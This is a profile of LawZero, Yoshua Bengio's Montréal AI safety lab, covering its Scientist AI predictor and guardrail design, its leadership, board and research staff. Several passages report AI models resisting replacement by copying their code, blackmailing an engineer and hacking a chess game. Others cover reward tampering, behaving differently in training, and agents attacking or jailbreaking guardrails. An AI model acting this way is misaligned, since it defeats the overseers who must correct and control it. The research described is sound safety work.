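# LawZero's leadership and research staff

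## LawZero and Yoshua Bengio's role in it

LawZero is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Montréal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it on 3 June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world truthfully without pursuing goals of its own. By contrast, companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, increasingly develop agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf.

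The laboratory grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, which Bengio also founded. The team worked inside Mila with donors' support during an incubation phase, and Mila then stayed on as operating partner. LawZero (2025) said in its opening announcement that the technical team had more than 15 researchers by launch day. Alex Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that many of the researchers still had connections to Mila in September 2026.

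LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate its work from market and government pressures, which it thinks could compromise safety. Two governments have since backed it, so its insulation from government pressure now presumably depends more on the terms of their support and on LawZero's board than on its nonprofit status.

### What Scientist AI asks of its builders

Companies train most current language models in two stages. A model first learns to predict human text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that people approve of. Bengio holds that each stage can give a model goals nobody chose. The first may teach it human drives such as self-preservation, and the second may teach it to seek approval in ways its designers would reject.

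Scientist AI is an attempt to build a capable system without either source of goals. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and some context from a user and returns the probability that the statement is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how they would train it.

The work starts with a preparation step that turns most text into records of who said what, where and when. The builders reserve plain factual form for things they can check, such as proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The predictor then learns to explain the records. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio gave the example of the claim that the Earth is flat. However many people repeat it, a shared false belief explains their statements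 better than a flat Earth does.

Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating prior beliefs on all the data. It must also satisfy a condition Bengio calls consequence invariance, which means training may score the predictor on how well it accounts for the data it already has, but never on what happens after someone acts on its answers. A predictor built this way can still forecast harm, which the first planned use relies on.

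That use is as a guardrail, a check on other AI systems. When another AI proposes an action, software uses the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause a particular harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues give an exact rule for the predictor's own answers. The software withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of the harm by at least a set threshold. People choose both the harm and the threshold. In November 2026, the Canadian publication Be Giant called this guardrail work Scientist AI's "first job" in *How to keep AI in check?* and reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

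LawZero's staffing needs can be inferred fairly directly from the design. It needs people to build the pipeline that separates claims from facts, for which Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. The training target requires specialists in probabilistic machine learning, and consequence invariance requires people who work on causality and the mathematics of training. A guardrail needs researchers who will attack it. All of this work also requires engineers who can train large models, since the argument so far is mostly theoretical.

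### What the scientific director decides

Bengio was President and Scientific Director when LawZero launched. He became Co-President and Scientific Director when LawZero appointed Sam Ramadori, a former technology executive, as a second president. LawZero said at the time that the co-presidency paired Bengio's scientific leadership with Ramadori's operational and strategic expertise.

The scientific half of that arrangement is broad. LawZero tells applicants on its recruitment page that its scientific direction rests on "new research and methods proposed by" Bengio. Researchers who join therefore work on a programme he proposed, whereas professors in a university department each choose their own subject. This probably makes Bengio's judgement about what to try next the most consequential at LawZero.

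The interview with 80,000 Hours is the best source on those judgements. Bengio usually says "we", so some may be collective decisions, but he is the one who explains and defends them.

LawZero is building the predictor first and using it as a guardrail, because companies can add a guardrail to the systems they already have. It plans to build an agent with the same safety properties next. Once an honest predictor exists, software can use it to choose actions that would probably achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. Bengio conceded that his earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic part and had left people wondering how it would help in a market where the demand is for agents.

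Bengio has also ruled out reinforcement learning as a training method. About three years before the interview, he showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." His argument applies even to a machine that only answers questions. If its training rewards accurate predictions over the long run, it could gain by lying today if the lie got it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Bengio's remedy is to train only on explaining past data. This constrains the staff, since reinforcement learning is a standard part of how the leading companies train their models.

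Then there are the experiments. Bengio described two kinds:

- Train small models, of under about 10 billion weights, from scratch with the new objective, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.
- Take a larger model that has already had its basic training and continue training it with the new objective. This costs far less than starting over and gives a more capable system, but it forfeits the mathematical guarantee.

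Both are meant to show that deception falls while ability holds up. Whether ability holds up is proving hard to measure. Most of the openly available models the team tried lost benchmark points after a little further training of any sort. Bengio attributed this to the models having overfitted to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore be hard to interpret.

LawZero is a small nonprofit that cannot afford to train a frontier model, so Bengio plans to build a proof of concept and use it to persuade companies to pay for the full-scale version. In the same interview, he also said that he would prefer a coalition of governments to control the most advanced systems. Much of his job as scientific director is therefore persuasion, and he does a lot of it in person. In a November 2025 keynote, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, for example,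 he argued that predictors with hidden goals make up a vanishingly small share of all possible predictors.

Bengio is listed first of sixteen authors on the July 2026 safety case, ten of whom give LawZero as an affiliation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) credits the work to a team under his leadership. He is listed last on the March 2026 non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), a position that machine learning papers usually give to the senior researcher. Others probably do much of the day-to-day supervision. LawZero's *Team* page lists a Senior Director of Research and a Senior Director of Research and Development, who were presumably hired for that purpose.

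### Why Bengio turned to safety

Bengio became known for his work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. He received the 2018 A.M. Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and is the most-cited living scientist in any field. In 2023 he decided to spend the rest of his career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* profile.

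Bengio explains the change partly by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October 2026 letter to frontier company staff in the publication Transformer, he wrote that he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find the fixes in time, which he calls motivated reasoning. The release of ChatGPT made it impossible for him to keep believing this.

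In *Introducing LawZero*, the blog post that announced the laboratory, Bengio explained why he founded it by pointing to experiments in which models had behaved as if they wanted to survive. One model, after learning that a new version would replace it, copied its code to where the new version would run. Another, in a test, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. A third, losing at chess, hacked the computer to win. Bengio compared AI development to driving on a mountain road in fog with his children and grandchild in the car.

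In the same post, Bengio writes that AI research, especially his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model, including the human capacity to act on goals. He now doubts that this is wise as machines approach human ability, because imitating humans also reproduces their bias and deceit. Scientist AI therefore breaks with a premise of his earlier work, and he is asking people who trained on that work to do the same.

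Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something terrible is unacceptable, so researchers should try several approaches at once. He does not claim to know that the companies' methods will fail. He told Fortune (2026) that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" within a year, and he credited this line of research.

### Many posts, one programme

LawZero is one of several commitments. Bengio is also:

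- full professor of computer science at Université de Montréal
- founder and scientific advisor of Mila
- holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a national research post
- chair of the International AI Safety Report, a multinational scientific assessment of AI risks
- a member of LawZero's own board of directors
- a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones

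Holding several posts takes time, and the co-presidency looks like a sensible answer, since somebody else runs the organisation. The overlaps between the posts need more thought. Fortune reported that the board exists partly to guide Bengio's research, and Bengio sits on it, as does Mila's chief executive. Founders often sit on their own boards, and a close link with Mila gives LawZero access to students and colleagues it would otherwise have to compete for. Still, a director who wanted to challenge the scientific programme would be challenging a fellow director who is also the founder. Outsiders also sometimes confuse LawZero with Mila. Be Giant's subheading, for example, credited Scientist AI to Mila.

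Bengio's chairmanship of the International AI Safety Report raises a milder version of the same question. He and his colleagues cite the Report for the risks that Scientist AI is supposed to address. Many other researchers contribute to the Report, so this is hardly self-citation. But Bengio now chairs an assessment of the field while advocating one solution, and readers of either document should know about the other.

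Bengio's reputation has clearly helped LawZero. When Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI in February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) introduced LawZero by naming its founder and his prize. The laboratory was then eight months old and had no product to show. Ministers seem to have had at least as much confidence in Bengio as in the system.

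The larger risk is that LawZero relies on one programme, although Bengio urges the field to pursue several. LawZero has announced three uses for Scientist AI (a guardrail, a tool for scientific research and eventually a safe agent), and all of them depend on the same predictor, so all three will disappoint if it does.

The safety case of July 2026 contains a theorem that caps the chance of training a dangerous predictor. The cap is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share, before training begins, of dangerous predictors among candidates with about the same training error. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. They acknowledge that they have not formally established the first for specific scenarios,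 and that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover human misuse or honest mistakes. LawZero has a detailed argument for optimism, but it still has a list of experiments to do.

Outside critics have focused on the guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a theoretical computer science paper, concludes that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. It also raises the question of why anyone would still use the untrusted model if Scientist AI were equally capable.

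Bengio accepts part of this criticism. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that a clever agent could search for the cases a weaker guardrail gets wrong, much as people find jailbreaks for chatbots. His first answer is that the predictor will also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, so that the guardrail can refuse when they seem unreliable. That helps only if those estimates stay accurate under attack, which experiments would have to test. His second answer is to build the agent itself on Scientist AI principles. This comes close to agreeing with the critics, since such an agent would replace the untrusted model.

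Bengio expects Scientist AI to be both safer and more capable than current models. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because, if it were true, he would expect the companies to be investing heavily in the idea. Bengio replied that they did not really understand it because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, which weakens the first explanation.

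## The executives and the board

Sam Ramadori, LawZero's Executive Director and co-president with Bengio, is mainly responsible for finding the money, staff and computing power that Bengio's programme needs. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, dated his appointment to 19 June 2025, sixteen days after LawZero's launch. LawZero announced it on Bluesky the same day. In a post two days earlier, LawZero had still called Bengio its president, so the co-presidency apparently began when Ramadori arrived.

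### How the presidents divide the work

When it announced the appointment, LawZero said it was starting to expand its technical team, raise more philanthropic money and put its governance strategy into action. Within the co-presidency, Ramadori is responsible for all three. He also represents LawZero abroad. Schenker interviewed him about AI safety for *Interview Of The Week* at a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin, China.

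Ramadori leaves the science to Bengio. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) quotes Ramadori on how the project began: "Yoshua basically said he could invent an AI model" with a different core from today's language models.

The division is less clear for products. Whether to offer a guardrail or build a complete model is partly a scientific question, since it depends on what the predictor can do, and partly a commercial one. Bengio has publicly defended starting with the guardrail. Catherine Saine, the vice-president for development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero still sees several ways for people to use its work. It could help companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, build its method into their models. It might also build a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude, which would cost far more and presumably need both presidents'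 support.

LawZero has not explained publicly who makes the final decision when the presidents disagree. The board is the natural place to settle a dispute, and Bengio would probably prevail there because he is a director and Ramadori is not.

The two men also stress different dangers. Bengio points to models that behave as if they wanted to survive. When Ramadori announced his move, he wrote that the last thing he wanted was for "malicious actors" to use AI for the wrong reasons, according to BetaKit's *BrainBox AI CEO Sam Ramadori joins Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero as co-president*. He later spoke to Patriquin about attacks on electricity grids and banks, and about biological weapons. Bengio's mathematical safety case does not cover human misuse, so protection against malicious users would have to come from the guardrail and whoever operates it.

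Ramadori treats sales as secondary. He told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is easy to say before there is a product to sell, but it is a good standard for a nonprofit, and the board could hold him to it.

### Ramadori's career

Ramadori began his career as a corporate lawyer, working for Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer in London and Borden Ladner Gervais in Toronto, according to the World Economic Forum's *Samuele Ramadori*. He then spent 15 years in private equity, investing for institutional asset managers and family offices, according to LawZero's *Sam Ramadori*. He was a managing partner at Walter Capital Partners and at Dundee Sarea, and worked at Brookfield.

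In 2019 Ramadori joined BrainBox AI, a Montréal company whose software runs heating and cooling systems in buildings to save energy. LawZero correctly calls him the company's former chief executive, while the World Economic Forum mistakenly says he founded it. When BrainBox AI made him president, it said he was replacing Sean Neely, who had co-founded the company in 2017. BetaKit identifies another co-founder, Jean-Simon Venne, who became head of BrainBox when Ramadori left.

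Ramadori helped build BrainBox. He led a $12 million funding round in April 2020, and the company had 190 employees when Trane Technologies, an Irish heating and cooling manufacturer, bought it in December 2024. He was chief executive until 13 June 2025, six days before LawZero announced his appointment. BetaKit reported that he would remain an executive consultant to BrainBox and Trane. A conflict of interest seems unlikely, since their business is far from AI safety.

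This prepared him well for much of his present job, since he has already raised money for a young technology company and managed its growth. However, LawZero's donors want safer AI instead of a financial return, and his published biographies list no experience running a research laboratory. He must therefore rely heavily on Bengio and the research directors to tell him whether the work is going well.

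The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Ramadori among 28 people the government asked in September 2025 to consult their networks and recommend actions during a 30-day "national sprint". He was one of three members assigned to security, alongside Shelly Bruce of the Centre for International Governance Innovation and James Neufeld, who runs samdesk. Four others, including Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, were assigned to safe AI systems and public trust, which sounds closer to LawZero's work.

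Hemmadi reported that Ramadori and Bengio had both supported the Liberal government's proposed AI law, which failed to pass. The task force gave Ramadori a formal way to present his views to a government that, by July 2026, he was asking for money.

### The vice-presidents

LawZero has four vice-presidents. Two came from Mila:

- **Justine Gauthier** is Vice-President, Legal and General Counsel, and secretary of the board. According to LawZero's *Justine Gauthier*, she has worked on the project since it began at Mila and earlier practised at Fasken, a large Canadian law firm. At Mila she was general counsel and head of AI governance, as the World Economic Forum's *Justine Gauthier* records. She also sits on an AI advisory board at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.
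- **Catherine Saine** is Vice-President, Development and Operations. LawZero's *Catherine Saine* traces her involvement to the incubation phase, when she handled strategic initiatives for Mila's chief executive. Patriquin reported that she moved to LawZero late in 2025, so she evidently worked on the project from Mila first. She began as a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright and later worked in management consulting, at Cirque du Soleil and at Cycle Momentum, which supports climate technology start-ups.

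**Maggie Da Prato**, Vice-President, Talent, began her career at the video game company Ubisoft and led human resources work at Stingray and Dentsu. As global head of people at Dialectica, she expanded its workforce in the Americas from just over 20 to more than 400 in three years, according to LawZero's profile, *Maggie Da Prato*. LawZero also wants to grow fast, though AI safety researchers are probably harder to recruit.

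The remaining vice-president heads marketing and strategic communications. LawZero identifies this person only by title, both on its team page and in a job advertisement, *Senior Communications Advisor*. The adviser will support the vice-president on strategy and write in English and French for philanthropists, board members, scientists and the public.

Ramadori, Gauthier and Saine all trained as lawyers, which should help with contracts and governance. Bengio and the research directors have to supply the scientific judgement.

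Gauthier is both general counsel and secretary, posts that one person often holds. As secretary she would normally organise the directors' meetings and keep their records, and as general counsel she works with the presidents every day. Directors who wanted to investigate a president would therefore need their own lawyer.

### The board and the Global Advisory Council

LawZero (2026) announced its board on 15 January 2026, seven months after the launch, along with the first member of its Global Advisory Council. The executive search firm Egon Zehnder, the nonprofit adviser Bridgespan and Borden Ladner Gervais, the law firm where Ramadori once worked, helped with recruitment and governance. LawZero announced a second council member on 5 March in *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026).

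| Name | Role | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Eitel | Chair of the board | Founder of the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, a charity for adolescent girls; earlier at the White House, Microsoft and Nike |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Director | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice; senior posts in three US administrations |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Director | Historian and author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*; co-founder of Sapienship, a social impact company |
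| Valérie Pisano | Director | President and chief executive of Mila; former chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil |
| John Rose | Director | Chief executive of Rolls-Royce Group, 1996–2011; senior adviser to Rothschild & Co |
| Yoshua Bengio | Director | Co-President and Scientific Director of LawZero; founder and scientific advisor of Mila |
| Stefan Löfven | Council member | Prime Minister of Sweden, 2014–2021; chair of a peace research institute in Stockholm |
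| Jacinda Ardern | Council member | Prime Minister of New Zealand, 2017–2023; co-founder of the Christchurch Call, an initiative against violent extremist content online |

The board may have changed since then. In June 2026, LawZero's team page listed a chair, three other directors and two council members, whom it called governors. Ardern's appointment explains the second governor. Counting Bengio, who was listed as co-president, the page showed only five of the six directors, though it had listed all six in March. Someone may have left, or LawZero may have omitted an entry.

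### What the board can do

LawZero gives the board and the council the joint task of overseeing its operations strategically and keeping it to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. In the March announcement, it replaced "operations" with the vaguer "long-term capability", though this may be only a change of wording. In both announcements, LawZero said that the two bodies' priorities for the coming year included fundraising, a strategy for computing power and a larger global presence, all of which help the presidents but do little to check them.

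A nonprofit's board can normally appoint and dismiss its chief executives. LawZero's board presumably has that power over both presidents, but LawZero did not confirm this in either announcement. It also did not say how long directors serve, who can remove them, or whether Bengio must step out when they discuss his work. The power to remove directors matters most, because directors would hesitate to overrule a founder who could remove them.

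The council is probably only advisory. Its members are volunteers, and their main contribution is likely to be access to governments. That would suit Bengio, who wants a coalition of governments to control the most advanced AI. Ardern also has experience with technology companies through the Christchurch Call, which brought them together with more than 50 countries and civil society groups. This experience is relevant because LawZero will have to persuade similar companies to adopt its guardrail.

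### Expertise and independence

The board has a lot of experience running institutions. Rose led an aircraft engine maker for 15 years, where development takes years and a safety failure can kill people. That is probably the closest any director other than Bengio has come to managing a technology with demands comparable to AI's. Cuéllar has worked in government and the courts, which should be useful to a laboratory with state backers. Eitel has founded two charitable organisations and served on the board of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

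The board has much less expertise in AI safety research. Bengio is the only director known for it. Cuéllar works on technology and governance, Harari writes about technology and power, and Pisano runs an AI institute but has a background in leadership and talent management. If Scientist AI scored worse than ordinary models and Bengio blamed the benchmarks, the other directors would have no other specialist on the board to tell them whether he was right. This is a serious gap if, as Fortune reported, the board exists partly to guide his research.

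There is a case for choosing directors this way. Boards spend much of their time on money, senior staff and mission, and a board full of AI researchers might share Bengio's assumptions. If a company offered to fund LawZero in return for exclusive use of its guardrail, these directors would be well placed to judge the offer. They could ask outside scientists, several of whom already appear on LawZero's team page, to review technical questions. The reviewers would need to report directly to the board rather than through Bengio.

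Pisano has a more ordinary conflict of interest. She runs Mila, which is LawZero's operating partner, and Patriquin found LawZero's staff working on the second floor of Mila's headquarters. Pisano has duties to both organisations, which presumably have to agree on office space and shared services, and terms that favour one may disadvantage the other. Bengio also has a post at Mila, LawZero's general counsel used to be Mila's, and Saine worked for Mila's chief executive.

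Pisano gives LawZero a director who knows Mila well and can resolve problems with it quickly. The usual safeguard would be for her and Bengio to abstain from decisions about Mila. Ramadori would be the natural person to negotiate with Mila on LawZero's behalf, since he came from outside it.

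## The researchers and what they work on

LawZero said at its launch that it had more than 15 researchers, but it named only Bengio. The best guide to the others is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), which set out the plan for Scientist AI four months before the launch. Twelve of its thirteen authors gave Mila as an affiliation, and none gave LawZero.

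| Author | Affiliation in February 2025 | Latest known position or link to LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila; Université de Montréal | Co-President and Scientific Director of LawZero |
| Michael Cohen | University of California, Berkeley | Berkeley; outside co-author of the July 2026 safety case |
| Damiano Fornasiere | Mila | Senior Research Scientist at LawZero |
| Joumana Ghosn | Mila | LawZero |
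| Pietro Greiner | Mila | Co-author of a preprint with LawZero researchers; employer unclear |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial College London; Mila | Commented on drafts of the safety case; employer unclear |
| Sören Mindermann | Mila | Unclear |
| Adam Oberman | Mila; McGill University | LawZero; McGill |
| Jesse Richardson | Mila | Unclear |
| Oliver Richardson | Mila; Université de Montréal | LawZero; Mila; Université de Montréal |
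| Marc-Antoine Rondeau | Mila | Unclear |
| Pierre-Luc St-Charles | Mila | Senior machine learning research scientist at LawZero |
| David Williams-King | Mila | Co-author of a preprint with LawZero researchers; employer unclear |

Six of the thirteen have a clear LawZero affiliation: Bengio, Fornasiere, Ghosn, Oberman, Oliver Richardson and St-Charles. Cohen has remained an outside collaborator. The other six researchers' affiliations are unclear because LawZero lists managers, directors and outside scientists on its team page, but not staff researchers.

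Professors and students can also hold Mila affiliations, so an affiliation didn't necessarily mean a job there. Fornasiere was certainly on Mila's staff, and held the same senior post there before moving to LawZero. St-Charles had held senior research roles at Mila, and MATS's *Pierre-Luc St-Charles* dates his arrival at LawZero to 2024, so LawZero was apparently already a distinct project well before its public launch.

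### Who signed the later papers

Two papers from 2026 show how the group has changed. The first, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a non-technical overview. Oliver Richardson dates it to 5 February in *Pieces*, but the PDF is dated 12 March. All five authors listed LawZero as their affiliation. Bengio, Fornasiere and Richardson had also co-written the 2025 paper, while Gaël Gendron and Iulian Serban were new.

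All five also co-wrote the July 2026 safety case, which has sixteen authors. Six of the sixteen had co-written the 2025 paper: Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere, Ghosn, Oberman and Oliver Richardson. Of the other ten, five listed LawZero as an affiliation (Gendron, Serban, Aton Kamanda, Vincent Mai and Francis Rhys Ward). The remaining five came from outside LawZero: four from Arb Research, a research consultancy, and one from Oxford.

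Seven people who signed the 2025 paper did not sign the safety case, but this does not mean that seven people left. St-Charles, one of the seven, works at LawZero. Jean-Pierre Falet, another LawZero scientist, signed none of the three papers, although he is thanked in the first for his comments. A paper's subject probably explains much of who signs it. The 2025 paper has no equations and covers everything from the dangers of reinforcement learning to a research plan. The safety case is mostly mathematics, so someone who builds benchmarks would have had less to add.

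Only Bengio, Fornasiere and Oliver Richardson co-wrote all three papers. Richardson calls the 2025 paper "a rough sketch of some ideas" that Bengio "has branded" Scientist AI. The three have done the most visible work to turn that sketch into a formal argument, and losing Fornasiere or Richardson would probably set the theory back more than their job titles suggest.

### The two research directors

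Philippe Beaudoin is Senior Director, Research. He was a senior engineer at Google, where he worked on recommendation systems for the Chrome browser. In 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Quebec artificial intelligence company. LawZero hired him from Waverly, a start-up he founded to explore how language and dialogue could make social networks more enriching.

Iulian Serban is Senior Director, Research and Development. He founded and ran Korbit Technologies, which built a learning platform and a code review tool. The platform helped teach software engineering and data science to more than 20,000 students. The tool reviewed code for hundreds of software companies and, according to LawZero, helped them find and fix more than 30,000 bugs. Like a guardrail, a code review tool checks work before it can do damage and becomes a nuisance if it raises too many false alarms.

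Their job titles suggest that Beaudoin manages the longer-term science and Serban turns it into something people can use. Serban spoke for the guardrail when LawZero released the safety case, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. But he is also an author on both of the 2026 papers, and Beaudoin is on neither, so the division is evidently not strict. Beaudoin's contribution may be mostly management, which author lists don't record.

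Serban wrote his doctorate on deep learning and conversational agents under Bengio and Joelle Pineau, who is now at Cohere. He therefore knows how Bengio thinks, which should save time. But Ramadori is getting part of his scientific advice on Bengio's programme from Bengio's former student. Such ties are common because Bengio has trained so many people in the field, and Serban has since run his own company, but this is still a reason to want outside scientific advice.

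### Building the mathematics

Oliver Richardson's earlier research bears most directly on how LawZero would train the predictor. It treats a model's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as a measure of how inconsistent a set of beliefs is. Suppose a predictor gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance. The two answers conflict, and training can correct them without waiting to see the weather. Bengio and colleagues cite this research, including Richardson's 2024 Cornell dissertation, when they describe training as removing inconsistencies. Training of this kind fits their condition of consequence invariance.

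Fornasiere, who came to the project from pure mathematics, studied constructive mathematics in Padua and logic in Amsterdam, then completed a doctorate in Barcelona in 2025 on duality theory and algebraic logic, which uses algebra to study logical systems. The predictor has to handle combinations of statements as well as single ones, and a logician is well suited to working out what such a system can express.

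Cohen has worked on the problem since before the 2025 paper, which relies on a result he published earlier with two co-authors. They showed that if an agent can take control of the mechanism that rewards it, its best strategy for maximising reward is to do so and protect itself. Bengio refuses to train Scientist AI by reinforcement learning partly because of arguments like this. In 2024 Cohen, Bengio, Fornasiere, Greiner, MacDermott and two others wrote *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, whose abstract appears on Mila's *Damiano Fornasiere* page. They searched for pessimistic but plausible hypotheses to derive limits on the chance that an action breaks a safety rule. A guardrail could then reject the action if such a hypothesis predicted harm. So at least five of the thirteen were working together on guardrails before they proposed Scientist AI.

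In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues consider how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. One of their examples is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. They suppose that the guardrail would have to let through 100 dangerous messages to each user, or 10,000 in all, to cause this harm. If 1% of comparable predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

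They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the resulting number is tiny almost entirely because the example treats the errors as independent. A predictor with one mistaken belief about what harms people could make thousands of these errors at once, and the real share might then be closer to 1% than to zero. Mathematics alone probably can't determine how often this happens.

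The theorists propose an experiment to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group those with about the same training error, and attack them to see how many are dangerous. A high count would refute the claim, but a low count wouldn't prove it, because the attackers might have missed some. The theorists therefore depend heavily on colleagues who are good at finding ways to make predictors fail.

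### Causes and probabilities

Besides the predictor, Scientist AI has a component that Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator. It proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates whether they are true. The researchers think only the predictor has to be neutral, because a misleading argument does little harm if a neutral predictor then assesses it. The generator should also state its claims about causes in a form that people can inspect, which would make any hidden goal easier to find.

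Gendron's research is close to this part of the design. Gendron and colleagues built Causal Cartographer, which extracts causal relationships from text and uses them to answer questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. It cut the cost of running the language model by up to 70%. Gendron also led an early evaluation of abstract reasoning in language models, which found that they adapted poorly to unfamiliar chains of reasoning.

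Questions about alternative circumstances matter for safety as well as for explanation. A published election forecast can change how people vote. A predictor that took account of this might learn to steer the world by choosing the forecast that makes itself come true. Fornasiere and colleagues propose instead asking the predictor, during training, how likely the event would be if it gave a particular answer. The trainers repeat the question for different answers, so the predictor never gains by picking one. They admit that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem, which Gendron's background fits well.

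Falet specialises in probabilistic inference, which means working backwards from evidence to its likely causes. According to MATS's page *Jean-Pierre Falet*, he earned a medical degree at McGill in 2017, completed a neurology residency in 2022 and then earned a master's in neuroscience, for which he developed machine learning methods to tailor treatment to patients. He is now completing a doctorate under Bengio while working at LawZero on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

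Falet moved to AI research from neurology, which requires similar reasoning. A neurologist infers a hidden cause from symptoms and has to consider several diagnoses while the evidence is thin. Scientist AI should do the same with its hypotheses, but nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for a system of that size. One open problem in the safety case is finding a fast approximation that still accounts for its own uncertainty, and Falet works on this kind of problem.

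### Testing models and building tools

St-Charles works on benchmarks and evaluation methods. He has a doctorate in computer vision and spent years applying machine learning to transport, natural resources and satellite data. In one project listed on Mila's page *Pierre-Luc St-Charles*, he and his colleagues collected seismic surveys from five mining sites and tested whether models trained at some sites still worked at others. LawZero faces the same question with a guardrail, because it will test the guardrail on known AI systems but users will rely on it with new ones.

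St-Charles also co-wrote *Active Attacks*, which describes how to train one language model to attack another. The researchers periodically retrain the victim model to resist the attacks that have already worked, which forces the attacker to find new weaknesses. In a comparison with the previous best method, this raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28%. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, which Bengio has ruled out for Scientist AI itself but which is consistent with the attacker's role, since an attacker is supposed to pursue a goal.

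Fornasiere also works on experiments. His MATS page, *Damiano Fornasiere*, lists research on situational awareness, meaning what a model can detect about its own circumstances. In one such experiment, described on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts, Alessandro Palmas, Bengio and Oliver Richardson disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence. They either switched off some of the activity or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed or which method they had used.

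The models had between 8 billion and 32 billion weights and came from three openly available families. All of them could easily pick out the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two methods apart. Developers have used the first method, called dropout, during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that could tell the difference might therefore behave well only during training.

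That is a worrying possibility, but the experiment falls short of demonstrating it. The researchers asked the models directly about the disturbance, so the answers don't show that the models would use the information unprompted. The work is still useful to LawZero, because showing that a predictor has no hidden agenda requires knowing what it can detect about its own training.

In another study, Bronzi, Fornasiere, Oberman and two co-authors looked for signs of planning in three openly available models. They trained probes, which are simple statistical tools for reading a model's internal activity. The probes could estimate a response's length before the model had produced any of it, according to the abstract on Mila's *Damiano Fornasiere* page. The researchers take this as evidence of something like a plan, but note that the model may not use it. Similar probes might one day help to check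 whether a predictor has goals, though goals are presumably much harder to detect than response length.

Some of the research has little to do with Scientist AI. Oberman, Williams-King, Fornasiere and colleagues found a way to make ordinary language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They trained the models on just 66 statements from personality psychology, none of which mentioned harm. Attacks on a standard test then almost never succeeded, and the models did as well as before on ordinary benchmarks. The process took minutes on a single chip. LawZero contrasts this kind of added fix with safety by design, but it could protect people long before Scientist AI is ready.

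Alessandro Palmas is one of the people who build the software for these experiments. He is an engineer with more than 15 years' experience of simulation and reinforcement learning in fields including aerospace, defence and robotics, according to LawZero's page *Alessandro Palmas*. His simulation experience should help with training data, since the 2025 plan relies heavily on artificial examples that come with their correct explanations. He also co-wrote PyINE, a framework that uses running code to draw out what a model can do and to oversee it. Fornasiere's list of preprints shows eight authors for PyINE, including St-Charles, Falet, Bronzi, Serban and Bengio. Four of the eight did not co-write any of the three Scientist AI papers, whose author lists leave out much of the staff.

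Many of the same people design the system and test models, which is a weakness in this arrangement. Fornasiere, for example, works on both the theory and the experiments. LawZero seems to have noticed, because its 2026 job posting, *Director, Evaluations*, sought someone to build an evaluations team that would stay independent of the main research.

### Scientists from outside

LawZero also lists eight people on its team page who hold posts elsewhere. Three are well placed to judge whether an AI system is safe:

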